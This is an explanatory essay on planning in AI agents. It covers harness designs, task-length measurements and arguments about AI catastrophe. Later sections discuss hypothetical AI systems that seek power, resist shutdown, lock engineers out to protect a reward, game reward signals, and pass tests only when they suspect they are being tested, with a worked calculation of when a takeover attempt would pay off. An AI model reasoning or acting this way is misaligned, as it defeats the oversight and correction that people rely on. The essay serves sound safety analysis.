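Stories are a slightly better comparison with long tasks, because they have to develop over hundreds or thousands of words. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories. Another language model divided the stories into 23,355 events, about 12 per story on average, and noted for each event whether something changed within a character, between characters or in the world around them. Probes could predict these types of change for at least the next four events.

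That isn't necessarily evidence of a plan for a third of the story, because a careful reader can often guess where a story is going. To check for this, Jung and colleagues also trained programs to make the same predictions from the text alone. The probes clearly beat these programs only for the next event, so any signal further ahead might reflect what the story so far had already made likely, without any hidden plan.

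A plan for several days of work is longer than a plan for a rhyme, and it also has to deal with events the planner doesn't control. A poet chooses every word of a couplet, but an agent that spends a week moving a company's records to a new system will find missing files and have to wait for people to reply. Its plan has to keep many subgoals in a workable order and change when one of them fails. None of these experiments found anything close to such a plan in a network's activations.

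These studies do not rule it out in the strongest models, however. The largest open model tested had 70 billion parameters, and several signs of planning grew stronger with model size. An agent also doesn't need to keep a week's plan in its activations if it can write the plan down and reread it later.

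## Do long-running agents need explicit plans?

An agent that works for hours can write its plan down, follow it, revise it or ignore it. What it does with the plan depends partly on the model and partly on the harness, the software that runs the model in a loop, carries out the actions it outputs and selects the text it receives next. Repairing a fault in a large program is a useful example because the agent has to find the fault before it can work out what the repair involves.

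Suppose an online shop's billing program, which has several thousand files, occasionally charges a customer twice. When the bank is slow to reply, the program sends the payment again under a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a second purchase. A nightly job that retries failed payments has the same bug. A user who doesn't know the cause asks an agent to stop the double charges.

### Four ways to run the repair

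Most harnesses use a loop called ReAct, short for "reason and act", which Shunyu Yao and colleagues proposed in 2022. The model writes a short thought, such as "the log may show when the second charge happens", and a request to open the log. The harness opens it and adds the contents to the conversation, and the model writes its next thought. This continues until the model writes that it has finished. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and classified only one under the loop itself, so researchers seem to take it for granted.

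In a plan-then-execute harness, the model writes the whole plan before it acts. Here the plan is to reproduce the double charge, find the faulty code in the checkout page, correct it and run the tests. The harness then hands out one step at a time, sometimes to a second model. The model wrote this plan before reading any code, and the fault isn't in the checkout page, so the harness should let it replan. Plan-and-Act, one of the systems in the survey, trains its planner separately because ordinary training doesn't teach language models to write plans that an agent can carry out.

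A tree search treats each possible action as a branch. The harness makes several copies of the program, tries a different change in each, runs the tests and continues from the most promising copy. If that branch fails, it goes back to an earlier copy. MuZero searches in a similar way but uses a learned model to predict the results of its actions, while the harness actually runs each change. As in classical planning, the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of steps. The agent also has to be able to undo its actions, which it can do by discarding a copy of the program but can't do after refunding a real customer.

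In the last arrangement, a lead agent divides the work among other agents, each usually running its own loop. One worker studies the bank's replies, another traces the code that sends payments, and a third writes a test that reproduces the double charge. They work at the same time and send summaries back to the lead agent. As in feudal reinforcement learning, no worker needs to know the overall goal. The main weakness is that a summary can leave out something important. If the worker reading the bank's replies notices the nightly job but doesn't mention it, the lead agent may never send anyone to fix it.

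| Architecture | Where the goal is | Where the plan is | Where the memory is |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct loop | In the user's request, at the top of the conversation | In the model's recent thoughts, if anywhere | In the conversation |
| Plan then execute | In the request that the planner reads | In a list that the harness stores | In the list and the results of finished steps |
| Tree search | In the tests or scores that rank the branches | In the best branch so far | In the tree, with a separate history for each branch |
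| Lead agent and workers | With the lead agent, while each worker has a subgoal | In the lead agent's instructions | In the agents' separate conversations and any shared files |

Commercial coding agents often mix these designs. They may run a ReAct loop in which the model keeps a to-do list and can start helpers as needed. Even a plain ReAct loop with no stored plan can involve planning, because the model can use a thought step to compare what two changes would do.

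### When the context fills up

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. Chen and colleagues distinguish between the size of this window, the number of steps in a task, and the system's ability to remember things between sessions. A harness can run a very long task with a short window by condensing the history as it goes.

In a ReAct loop, the history grows with every file the agent opens. Suppose the agent notices the nightly job in its second hour, decides to deal with it later, and fills its context window in the fifth. If the harness deletes the oldest text, the agent loses its record of the job. The same happens if the harness has the model summarize the history and the summary omits the job. The agent may then repair the main payment code, see the tests pass and report success while the nightly job goes on charging people twice. The agent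 can also overlook the job before the window is full, because models use information in the middle of a long text less reliably than information near either end.

A plan file is a simple way to keep an agent from losing track of tasks when its conversation is summarized. If the agent writes "check the nightly job" in a file, and the harness shows it the file after every summary, the agent will still see the item after the original conversation is gone. The file serves as memory here, and it would help even if the agent had never compared the consequences of two actions. The usefulness of to-do lists is therefore not by itself evidence that long tasks require planning.

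Notes also go out of date. Chen and colleagues describe a benchmark that tests memory when facts change during a long task. Seven systems averaged 27.9 per cent on it. A plan file that still lists a finished repair could lead the agent to do it again. It is worse if the file marks a failed repair as finished, because the agent could then leave the fault unfixed.

Other harnesses keep material out of the context window. Context-Folding removes the detailed history of a subtask once the agent has completed it. Task-decoupled planning gives each subgoal its own context, so that a mistaken belief from one subtask doesn't spread to the rest. These systems depend on goal decomposition, but they use it largely to control what the model reads.

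### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose the repair takes 100 steps, a mistake at any step ruins it, and the agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent.

Now suppose the agent divides the work into ten parts of ten steps, checks each part and retries it once if it is wrong. A part succeeds at the first attempt with a probability of 0.99^10, or about 90.4 per cent, and fails twice in a row less than 1 per cent of the time. The chance that all ten parts succeed is

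$$\left[1-\left(1-0.99^{10}\right)^2\right]^{10} \approx 0.91$$

The retries add only about ten steps on average. If the agent checked only at the end, and retried all 100 steps once if it had failed, it would succeed about 60 per cent of the time and take about 163 steps on average. Frequent checks are better because the agent has less work to redo and has to get far fewer steps right in a row.

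This calculation assumes that a second attempt is independent of the first, but an agent that failed because it misunderstood the code will probably misunderstand it again. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed group. If a retry in the billing example worked 50 per cent of the time instead of 90, the chance of success would fall from 91 to 61 per cent.

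Correlated errors also raise a single unchecked run's chance of success above 37 per cent. For the same average reliability per step, mistakes that cluster in a few runs leave more of the other runs free of mistakes. Agents also notice some of their own mistakes, for instance when a command returns an error message, and correct them before they do any harm. The 37 per cent figure is therefore a poor forecast for any real agent, though it shows how quickly small, uncorrected errors add up.

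The calculation also assumes perfect checks. METR (2025) tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on real software issues, and the agent's changes passed the maintainers' tests 38 per cent of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the changes by hand and found that none was ready to merge. Weak tests have also inflated scores on SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real programming problems. Chen and colleagues describe an audit in which about 31 per cent of the apparently successful repairs passed only because the tests were too weak. In another 33 per cent, the problem's description or comments already contained the solution. Removing both groups cut one leading system's score from 12.47 to 3.97 per cent.

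If the billing agent's checks missed one faulty part in five, its chance of success would be about 76 per cent, even with independent retries. If the retries were also not independent, it would be about 55 per cent.

Asking a model to check itself is not a dependable substitute for tests. In a comparison from the same survey, GPT-3.5 answered 66 per cent of questions correctly and, with no outside help, corrected 26.8 per cent of its errors. The strongest model answered 94 per cent correctly but corrected only 16.7 per cent of its errors. The proposed explanation is that a strong model's remaining mistakes are deeper and harder to find. These models are old, and the pattern may not hold for current ones.

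The agent doesn't have to plan the ten parts itself to get these benefits. A programmer could write a harness that runs the tests after every tenth action. The agent's own plan can work better if it schedules tests for when the results would be informative, such as just after the agent has reproduced the double charge. Tests run after every tenth action might fail only because the program is half rewritten.

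### Planning everything first, or one step at a time

Chen and colleagues cite a fairly direct comparison of the two approaches. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) gave agents about 3,000 questions that they had to answer by calling tools, such as database queries and document searches. One question is whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. The agent has to look up Google and Instagram, follow the link from Instagram to its parent company, and compare the two companies' employee counts.

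Otani and colleagues compared a full-plan agent, which wrote out all its tool calls before making any and replanned only if a call failed, with a step-by-step agent, which read the result of each call before writing the next. Across four language models, they found no statistical evidence that working step by step was more accurate, and the full-plan agents used between a half and a third as many tokens. This held for longer chains of calls, for questions with more parallel branches and for tools that required more precise requests. Full plans had looked brittle in many earlier experiments, but some of those experiments gave the planner no way to replan after a failure.

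The result is convincing for questions like these, where the agent can tell from the start what the answer will involve. It may not extend to the billing repair, where the second step depends on what the first one finds. In the database tasks, a call counted as a failure only if it returned no valid result. If a query returned the wrong parent company, nothing would prompt the full-plan agent to reconsider, whereas a step-by-step agent would at least read the name before going on. Otani and colleagues accept that working step by step may still be better for exploratory tasks. Their experiment also compares two ways of planning, so it can't show that an agent could do without planning.

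In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) are much more critical of step-by-step agents. They treat ordinary reasoning as a greedy policy, which takes whichever available action has the most immediate appeal. To test this, they had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answer questions by following links between facts in a graph. One version took the most appealing link at each step, another used beam search to keep several of the most appealing partial routes, and a third simulated where the links would lead before choosing.

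The version that looked ahead lost accuracy more slowly as the routes grew longer. The other two often began with a trap, a link that looked right but led to a bad part of the graph. All three versions did equally well when the researchers forced them to begin with a correct link, and all three failed when forced into a trap. This suggests that most of the value of looking ahead in this task came from the first choice.

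Wang and colleagues also prove that a greedy agent can do arbitrarily badly. If the agent prefers action A to action B, there can be an environment in which A leads to nothing and B leads to an enormous reward one step later. Keeping more partial routes doesn't solve the problem, because the environment can contain enough attractive dead ends to take up all the routes the agent keeps. Looking one step ahead is enough in some of these environments, but any fixed amount of look-ahead can fail in a similar way. For example, if the agent simulates three steps, the reward can come on the fourth.

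The argument depends on whether language models reason greedily. A greedy choice works very well if the scores already reflect what will happen later, as they largely did for the chess network trained on Stockfish's estimates. A model in a ReAct loop can also look ahead, even if the harness doesn't require it, by writing "if I change the waiting time, the nightly job will still send the payment twice" before it picks an action. The proofs apply to agents that ignore later consequences, and the experiments show that a small model from 2024 behaved badly when its harness made it choose greedily. Neither shows that current models choose greedily when they can reason freely.

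The paper's own method, FLARE, is better evidence that planning helps. It adds a tree search and commits to only one action before searching again. With FLARE, the small Llama model often beat the much stronger GPT-4o, which was reasoning step by step. However, the environments were deterministic, and the search had access to the exact result of each action. A coding agent with a good copy of the program has something close to this, but an agent negotiating with a supplier does not.

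### Learning to chain steps together

Experiments on commercial models can't easily show where an ability to plan comes from, because outsiders don't know what data the models were trained on. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* by training small language models from scratch on artificial crafting tasks. A model might have to make a "starquench vial" from a list of ingredients, some of them irrelevant, by first making the intermediate items that the recipe requires. Short tasks took one to five steps, and long ones nine or more.

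One model learned to name its next action directly, while another learned to first write out the items it needed, their recipes and what each recipe would produce. Writing first raised the average success rate from 89.5 to 98.9 per cent on short tasks and by 45.8 percentage points on long tasks. The direct model learned faster at first and used less text, but it levelled off at a much lower success rate. This is strong evidence that written planning can help with long tasks, but it doesn't show which part of the writing helped, because the text combined goal decomposition, recall of recipes and prediction of results.

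Practice on long tasks also mattered. A model trained only on short tasks solved 93 per cent of new short tasks in at least one of eight attempts, but none of the long ones. Adding medium-length tasks to the training raised its success on long tasks to 2.7 per cent. Also adding 5 per cent of the available long tasks raised it to 11.5 per cent, and adding half of them raised it to 78.5 per cent. Being able to do each step was evidently not enough for these models to combine many steps.

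Bad examples did the most damage on long tasks. When poor solution patterns outnumbered good ones by two to one, the model could still do some short tasks, but its success on medium and long tasks fell almost to zero. Later training could not always correct this. Men and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with one reward at the end of a task worked in a narrower range of cases than learning from a good teacher's judgement of every word the model wrote.

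A written forecast is useful only if it is accurate. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to attach a probability of success, *q*, to each plan. The model's reward was 1 − (1 − q)² if it succeeded and −q² if it failed, so an estimate of 80 per cent gave 0.96 after a success and −0.64 after a failure. An agent with accurate estimates could use them to decide when to abandon a plan. Otani and colleagues' full-plan agents abandoned a plan only after a tool call had failed.

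### Model or harness?

Chen and colleagues argue that the harness, more than the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete. The ARC-AGI-3 results support this, since GPT-6 Astra scored much higher, without retraining, in the harness that preserved its reasoning between actions. But language models also improved greatly at Blocksworld between 2023 and 2025 in tests that gave them no outside planner, so a good part of the progress came from better models.

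The crafting experiments suggest how the two can substitute for each other. A harness that split a long task into short ones might have let the model trained only on short tasks succeed, since it was good at those. But either a person has to write that decomposition into the harness or a model has to produce it, and a harness that gets its plan from a model depends on that model's ability to plan.

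More structure is not always better. Chen and colleagues discuss harnesses whose elaborate decomposition gave each step guidance that didn't fit it. They also describe a study of 439 agent applications in which developers devoted over 70 per cent of their testing to tools and workflows, and under 5 per cent to the part where the model plans. Developers may therefore know less about how reliably their agents plan than about how reliably the tools and workflows run.

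Researchers could try to separate the contributions of the model and the harness by running old and new models in both old and new harnesses. The separation would be imperfect because developers increasingly train models on the kind of loop they will run in, so a capable model may do badly in a harness just because it is unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues list the question of how to separate the two among the field's main unsolved measurement problems.

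### How long a task can agents finish?

METR measures a model and a harness together. It pays skilled people to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and then has an agent attempt each task six times. It fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon (the value of *t* at which the formula gives one half), and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 1, the agent would succeed at 80 per cent of three-hour tasks.

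A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. METR excludes work that splits trivially into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task. This makes the time horizon a reasonable measure of how well a system handles steps that depend on one another. It doesn't measure whether the system used an explicit plan, and METR's harnesses include both plain ReAct loops and commercial coding agents.

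The estimates for the best models have become very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and its successor, Opus 4.6, at about 12, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks at that stage took eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for just five of those (METR, 2026). METR later warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

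In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report from The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would increase tenfold each year.

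A steady doubling of AI time horizons doesn't necessarily mean a steady gain in ability, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

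The longest horizons also come from tasks with clear criteria for success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found that none of six models met the standard expected of an employee on the group's own work. An agent can recover from many mistakes if a test reveals them, but a plan for vaguer work may have few points where anyone can tell whether it is going well.

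OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for work inside the company. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that agents completed these shares of research tasks without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

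Success also varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that people remain central to AI development. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports the company's earlier finding that more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

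Success fell more slowly with task length than it would if a task of twice the length were two shorter tasks in a row with independent errors. On that assumption, October's success rate of 46 per cent would have dropped to 21 per cent when task length doubled, but it dropped only to 35 per cent. For March, the same calculation gives 5 per cent, and the actual rate was 13 per cent. The agents may have corrected their own mistakes, or their errors may have clustered. Researchers may also have assigned long tasks only when they expected an agent to succeed.

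### Ten thousand agents

Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents found the company's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, their combined running time was about a century.

The number of agents is weak evidence of how much planning they did. A lead agent might have proposed a chain of intermediate results and assigned each one to a group of workers. Such a team depends heavily on its decomposition, because a false intermediate result can waste the work of everyone who relies on it. Or thousands of agents might each have tried to solve the whole problem separately. If each attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of 10,000 would almost certainly succeed. But attempts by copies of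 one model are unlikely to be independent, because the copies tend to miss the same things.

Either method works better in mathematics than in most other fields, because a computer can check a finished proof, as it did in this case. The team can produce any number of wrong proofs and lose only computing time. Ten thousand agents repairing the billing program would have no equally good check. Their tests could all pass while the nightly job was still broken, and the fault would go unnoticed until customers found it.

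## Why do many accounts of AI catastrophe put planning at the centre?

A coding agent that leaves a bug in a billing program does harm, but it doesn't stop the company from fixing the bug later. Many accounts of AI catastrophe are about systems that would resist correction. These accounts usually explain the resistance by *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that many different final goals give reasons to pursue the same means, such as resources and continued operation.

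### From a goal to a reason to seek power

The idea that some means help with a wide range of goals goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014). In Carlsmith's summary, these means include staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources.

Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, A and B, but a flaw in its objective leads it to supply only town A during certain storms. Town B suffers, but humanity is in no danger. The system would be more worrying if it hacked into other computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or resisted when engineers tried to disconnect it. The argument that it might do so has five steps:

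1. The system has a goal that its designers did not intend, such as supplying only town A.
2. Power would help it achieve that goal. More computers would improve its calculations, and it can't supply anyone once engineers have switched it off. The same is true of most other goals.
3. The system notices this. It predicts what having more power would bring about, and the prediction counts in favour of actions that gain or keep power.
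4. Nothing outweighs that reason, such as the risk of getting caught or a limit built into the goal.
5. The system therefore seeks power in ways its designers did not intend.

The argument first relies on planning at step 3. Step 2, which some researchers have formalized as theorems, is about which means are useful, and it can be true of things that don't plan. A thermostat with a spare battery would keep a house warm more reliably, but it can't predict this and will never try to get one.

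Many objections concern step 4. One is that most people don't spend their lives pursuing power. Carlsmith replies that power usually takes them a lot of effort to get. Few people would devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Laws, moral scruples and other people of roughly equal ability also restrain them. An AI system might lack such restraints unless its developers managed to supply them.

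*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay on the standard arguments, distinguishes having some reason to act from having enough reason. Someone who wants money has some reason to rob a badly guarded bank, but usually has better reasons not to. Instrumental convergence is much more convincing as a claim that an AI would have some reason to seek things such as power than as a prediction that it would seek them.

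Step 3 could also fail, even in a capable planner. Training might teach the grid system never to consider plans that involve gaining power, much as most people never consider murder when making plans. Carlsmith thought this possible but difficult, because the system would have to keep overlooking something it could work out from its own model of the world. He also listed this part of the argument among those most likely to mislead. A system might meet a loose definition of a planner without planning consistently enough for anyone to predict that it would seek power whenever power was useful.

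His experimental example comes from OpenAI, which trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world and rewarded them only for hiding or for finding the other team. The agents learned to take control of blocks and ramps and lock them in place. This supports step 2, since controlling the objects helped them. But they could have learned it by trial and error, so the example doesn't show that they predicted the benefit.

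### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith built a longer argument around instrumental convergence, covering the period up to 2070. It concerns systems with three properties. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. *Agentic planning* is his term for planning in the loose sense. *Strategic awareness* means that the world model a system uses to plan represents the effects of gaining or keeping power fairly accurately. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use that prediction in its plans.

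A system can have one of these properties without the others. AlphaGo plans, but it has no strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. A language model might contain a lot of information about power but lack strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense if it didn't use that information to make plans.

A combination of systems can also have these properties. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's strategic work with systems that together pursue long-term earnings, though none does so alone. One system predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings, and another generates plans that score well on that prediction. A third predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks.

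In the table, each probability assumes that the premises above it are true. The last column multiplies the probabilities together.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability (2021) | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
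| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent and called it highly unstable. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1 to 40 per cent. In May 2022, he added a note that raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

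Whether developers will build planners has a modest effect on Carlsmith's total. If the second premise were certain and his other numbers stayed the same, the total would rise to 6.4 per cent. If the first premise were certain too, it would be 9.9 per cent. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether developers can control what such systems seek and whether people would contain the failures.

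Carlsmith's total also excludes catastrophes that don't centre on AI systems seeking power. He noted that systems without all three properties might also seek power, and said he would add a percentage point or two for cases that don't fit his premises. His argument as written therefore depends on planning, but he didn't claim that planning is necessary for catastrophe.

### Why developers would build planners

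Carlsmith gave three reasons to expect developers to build planning systems, and put the most weight on how useful those systems would be. Planning suits unfamiliar situations that offer few chances for trial and error, such as running a scientific experiment, launching a product or fighting a war, and many of the smaller jobs these involve.

Another reason is that planners may be the cheapest systems to build, even for work that doesn't require planning. Carlsmith gives the analogy that if flammable wood is the cheapest material for tables, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. Similarly, the most efficient way to automate many jobs might be to train one system that plans and understands the world broadly, then adapt it to each job.

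Planning could also arise as a by-product of training a system to do something else. A developer might train a network to predict text and, without realising it, produce one that plans internally. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied is a small example. It formed plans for moving boxes although it had no built-in search procedure.

Carlsmith was wary of his own reasoning here because he thought people had a poor record of predicting that an AI would need an ability just because humans use it for the same task. The chess network that reached grandmaster level, for example, did so without search, which human players rely on. But the commercial argument looks stronger than it did in 2021, because companies now sell agents that work through long tasks and write plans as they go. It is less clear how many of these agents have strategic awareness and use it to choose their actions.

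### Does finishing long tasks require wanting things?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), links long-horizon ability to danger more directly. In 2023, AI systems were bad at long projects and didn't seem to want much. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he argued that these were "more-or-less the same fact".

He counts a system as wanting an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, it would make sense to describe it as having a goal.

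Long projects in the real world keep running into surprises. Soares argues that a system heading in a new direction after each surprise won't reliably finish anything, so the systems that do finish must keep returning to some target.

He also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that the system's target may not be the one it was trained on. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans came to want good meals, warm beds and admiring friends. These wants led to many descendants until people invented birth control. An AI could likewise do well in training while pursuing something that only happened to go along with what its developers wanted. If it had also become very good at getting past obstacles, it would treat people who tried to shut it down as another obstacle.

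MIRI's public case relies on a similar claim. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Soares, consider it very likely that AI far more capable than humans will behave in a goal-oriented way and pursue the wrong goals.

Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, disagreed in the comments under Soares's post, arguing that a system can be good at answering "which action would maximise X?" without wanting X, because it might answer the same question about Y just as well. Suppose a shop asks a model how to sell more umbrellas on Monday and how to sell more sun cream on Tuesday. If the model gives excellent advice both times, that shows it knows how to sell things, but not that it prefers umbrellas.

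Christiano accepted that language models adapt to obstacles when someone asks them to achieve something. But the user can then change what the system pursues by changing the request. He said arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what a system wants. He accused Soares of switching between two meanings of "wanting". In one, a system that succeeds at a long task wants something more or less by definition. The other is the kind of wanting that leads a system to undermine safety measures.

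A defender of Soares can reply that nobody can ask for a complete plan at the start of a long project, because it would need a branch for every possible surprise. People therefore have to keep consulting the system as events unfold. At that point the system is steering the project, even if every output is formally an answer to a question.

But an AI can steer a project step by step without having a lasting goal. Another commenter imagined a six-month project in which, during training, a human reviews each hour of the AI's work and rates how much it seems to help. This would train the system to take actions that the reviewer expects to work, rather than to secure the final result by any means. The commenter compared this to how employees of a corporation can complete a long project by satisfying their bosses. Training this way might be less efficient than training on final results, but those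 results are slow and expensive to collect.

Soares seems right that reliable success at long, unpredictable tasks requires something that keeps bringing the work back to its target. That could be a network's learned preferences, a line in a plan file, or a manager who checks the work. We therefore can't infer from this claim about behaviour whether the goal will survive a new request, or whether the AI will defend it. Agents now finish much longer tasks than they did in 2023 and mostly take those tasks from their users, which fits both views.

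Christiano's reply is only partly reassuring, however. Being able to change an agent's goal with a new prompt doesn't help much if the agent does serious damage while pursuing the old one. An agent could also treat people as obstacles to the goal they gave it, and block the new prompt.

### Long plans from short-term goals

An agent can behave as if it had a long-term goal even if it cares about nothing beyond the end of the day. Suppose a company's business agent loses its memory every night. Each morning, it reads the accounts, writes the ten-year plan it predicts will earn the most, carries out the first step and stops. Its goal is to do that day's work well. Because the next morning's agent has the same training and reads nearly the same accounts, it usually writes a similar plan and takes the next step. After a year, the agent's actions look like those of someone pursuing ten-year profits.

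Robots that plan with learned world models already use this loop over much shorter periods, by taking the first few actions of a plan and then planning again. The loop also makes long-term agents easier to train, because experienced managers can judge a plan on the day the agent writes it, and the company doesn't have to wait ten years to find out whether each plan worked.

It is debatable whether this agent has a long-term goal, but it does in the sense that it judges plans by their predicted results ten years away. If gaining power would raise profits, and the agent's predictions are accurate, its plans should include steps towards power whether or not it cares what happens tomorrow. An agent that copies the plans of human experts may be safer, since it would tend to inherit their limits and scruples.

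The agent can also accumulate power without being better than people at forecasting. Money and influence are useful in most possible futures, so a planner can do well by gathering them without knowing in detail how it will use them. But people with good AI tools could do the same, and would compete with it.

The agent has no reason to scheme for its own benefit over many days. Suppose training has gone wrong and the agent's real goal is to raise the number that records its rating for the day. It won't spend months working towards control of the computer that stores the number, because that would do nothing for today's rating. But if its business plans happen to have given it access to that computer, it can change the number immediately. More seriously, it might lock the engineers out to keep the number high until the end of the day. Developers who look only for long-term scheming could miss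 this danger.

### The problem with testing

Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell argued in *Science* in 2024 that no safety test would be reliable for a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent. They define such an agent as one that chooses between plans by how well it expects them to serve a goal over a long period. They are especially concerned about agents trained by reinforcement learning to maximise reward. If people can withhold the reward, such an agent has an incentive to take control of it and prevent people from interfering, if it sees an opportunity.

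A test that gives the agent a real opportunity to escape human control could itself cause the disaster. If the test withholds that opportunity, a capable agent may realise this and behave well, and the testers will learn little about what it would do with a real one.

Suppose the agent values taking control at 100, continuing to work normally at 10 and being shut down at 0. Suppose also that an attempt to take control always succeeds in the real world, but always fails in a test and gets the agent shut down. If the agent thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that it is in a test, an attempt has an expected value of 5, which is less than 10, so it keeps working normally. If it thinks the chance is 50 per cent, an attempt has an expected value of 50, so it tries to take control. Its goal is the same in both cases, and it would pass any number of tests that it recognised as tests.

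This reasoning requires more planning than step 3 of instrumental convergence does. Besides noticing that power would help, the agent has to predict how people will react, judge whether its surroundings are real, and give up an immediate gain for a later one. It must also care about something beyond the test. The business agent that cares only about today's rating gains nothing from passing a test to be deployed next month, although it might behave well because the test itself rewards good behaviour.

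Carlsmith was less pessimistic about testing. He expected ordinary tests to reveal many problems unless a system was actively and successfully deceiving its developers, and he thought such deception required a fairly specific set of incentives. But he warned that a system with long-term goals might keep behaving well long after deployment, until seeking power was worth the risk.

The dilemma is most convincing for tests that judge a system only by its behaviour. Researchers can also examine a network's activations, as they did with the Sokoban agent, and might find a plan that the system hasn't acted on. So far, though, they have found plans for a puzzle or a line of verse, which is a long way from detecting a hidden intention in a highly capable agent. Developers could also learn from weaker systems that try to escape and fail.

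### Christiano's warning

In 2023 Christiano thought Soares was overstating his case, but by 2026 he was giving very high estimates of the danger himself. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible. A week later he told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. Carlsmith's revised estimate was above 10 per cent, but it covered the whole period to 2070.

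Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and sits on its safety committee. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano said he was speaking as a private citizen.

In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) summarises the concern that he and Geoffrey Hinton raised in the lectures. Developers train AI systems to get high scores, often based on people's ratings of their answers, but a high score isn't the same as real help. As the systems become more capable, they learn to game the grading. Christiano similarly wrote under Soares's post that a system which earns high reward in many situations is particularly likely to want reward, or something that goes along with it.

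Gaming a score doesn't require planning. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an agent trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. The agent learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, which scored more than finishing the race. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so an agent can learn such a trick by trial and error without predicting anything.

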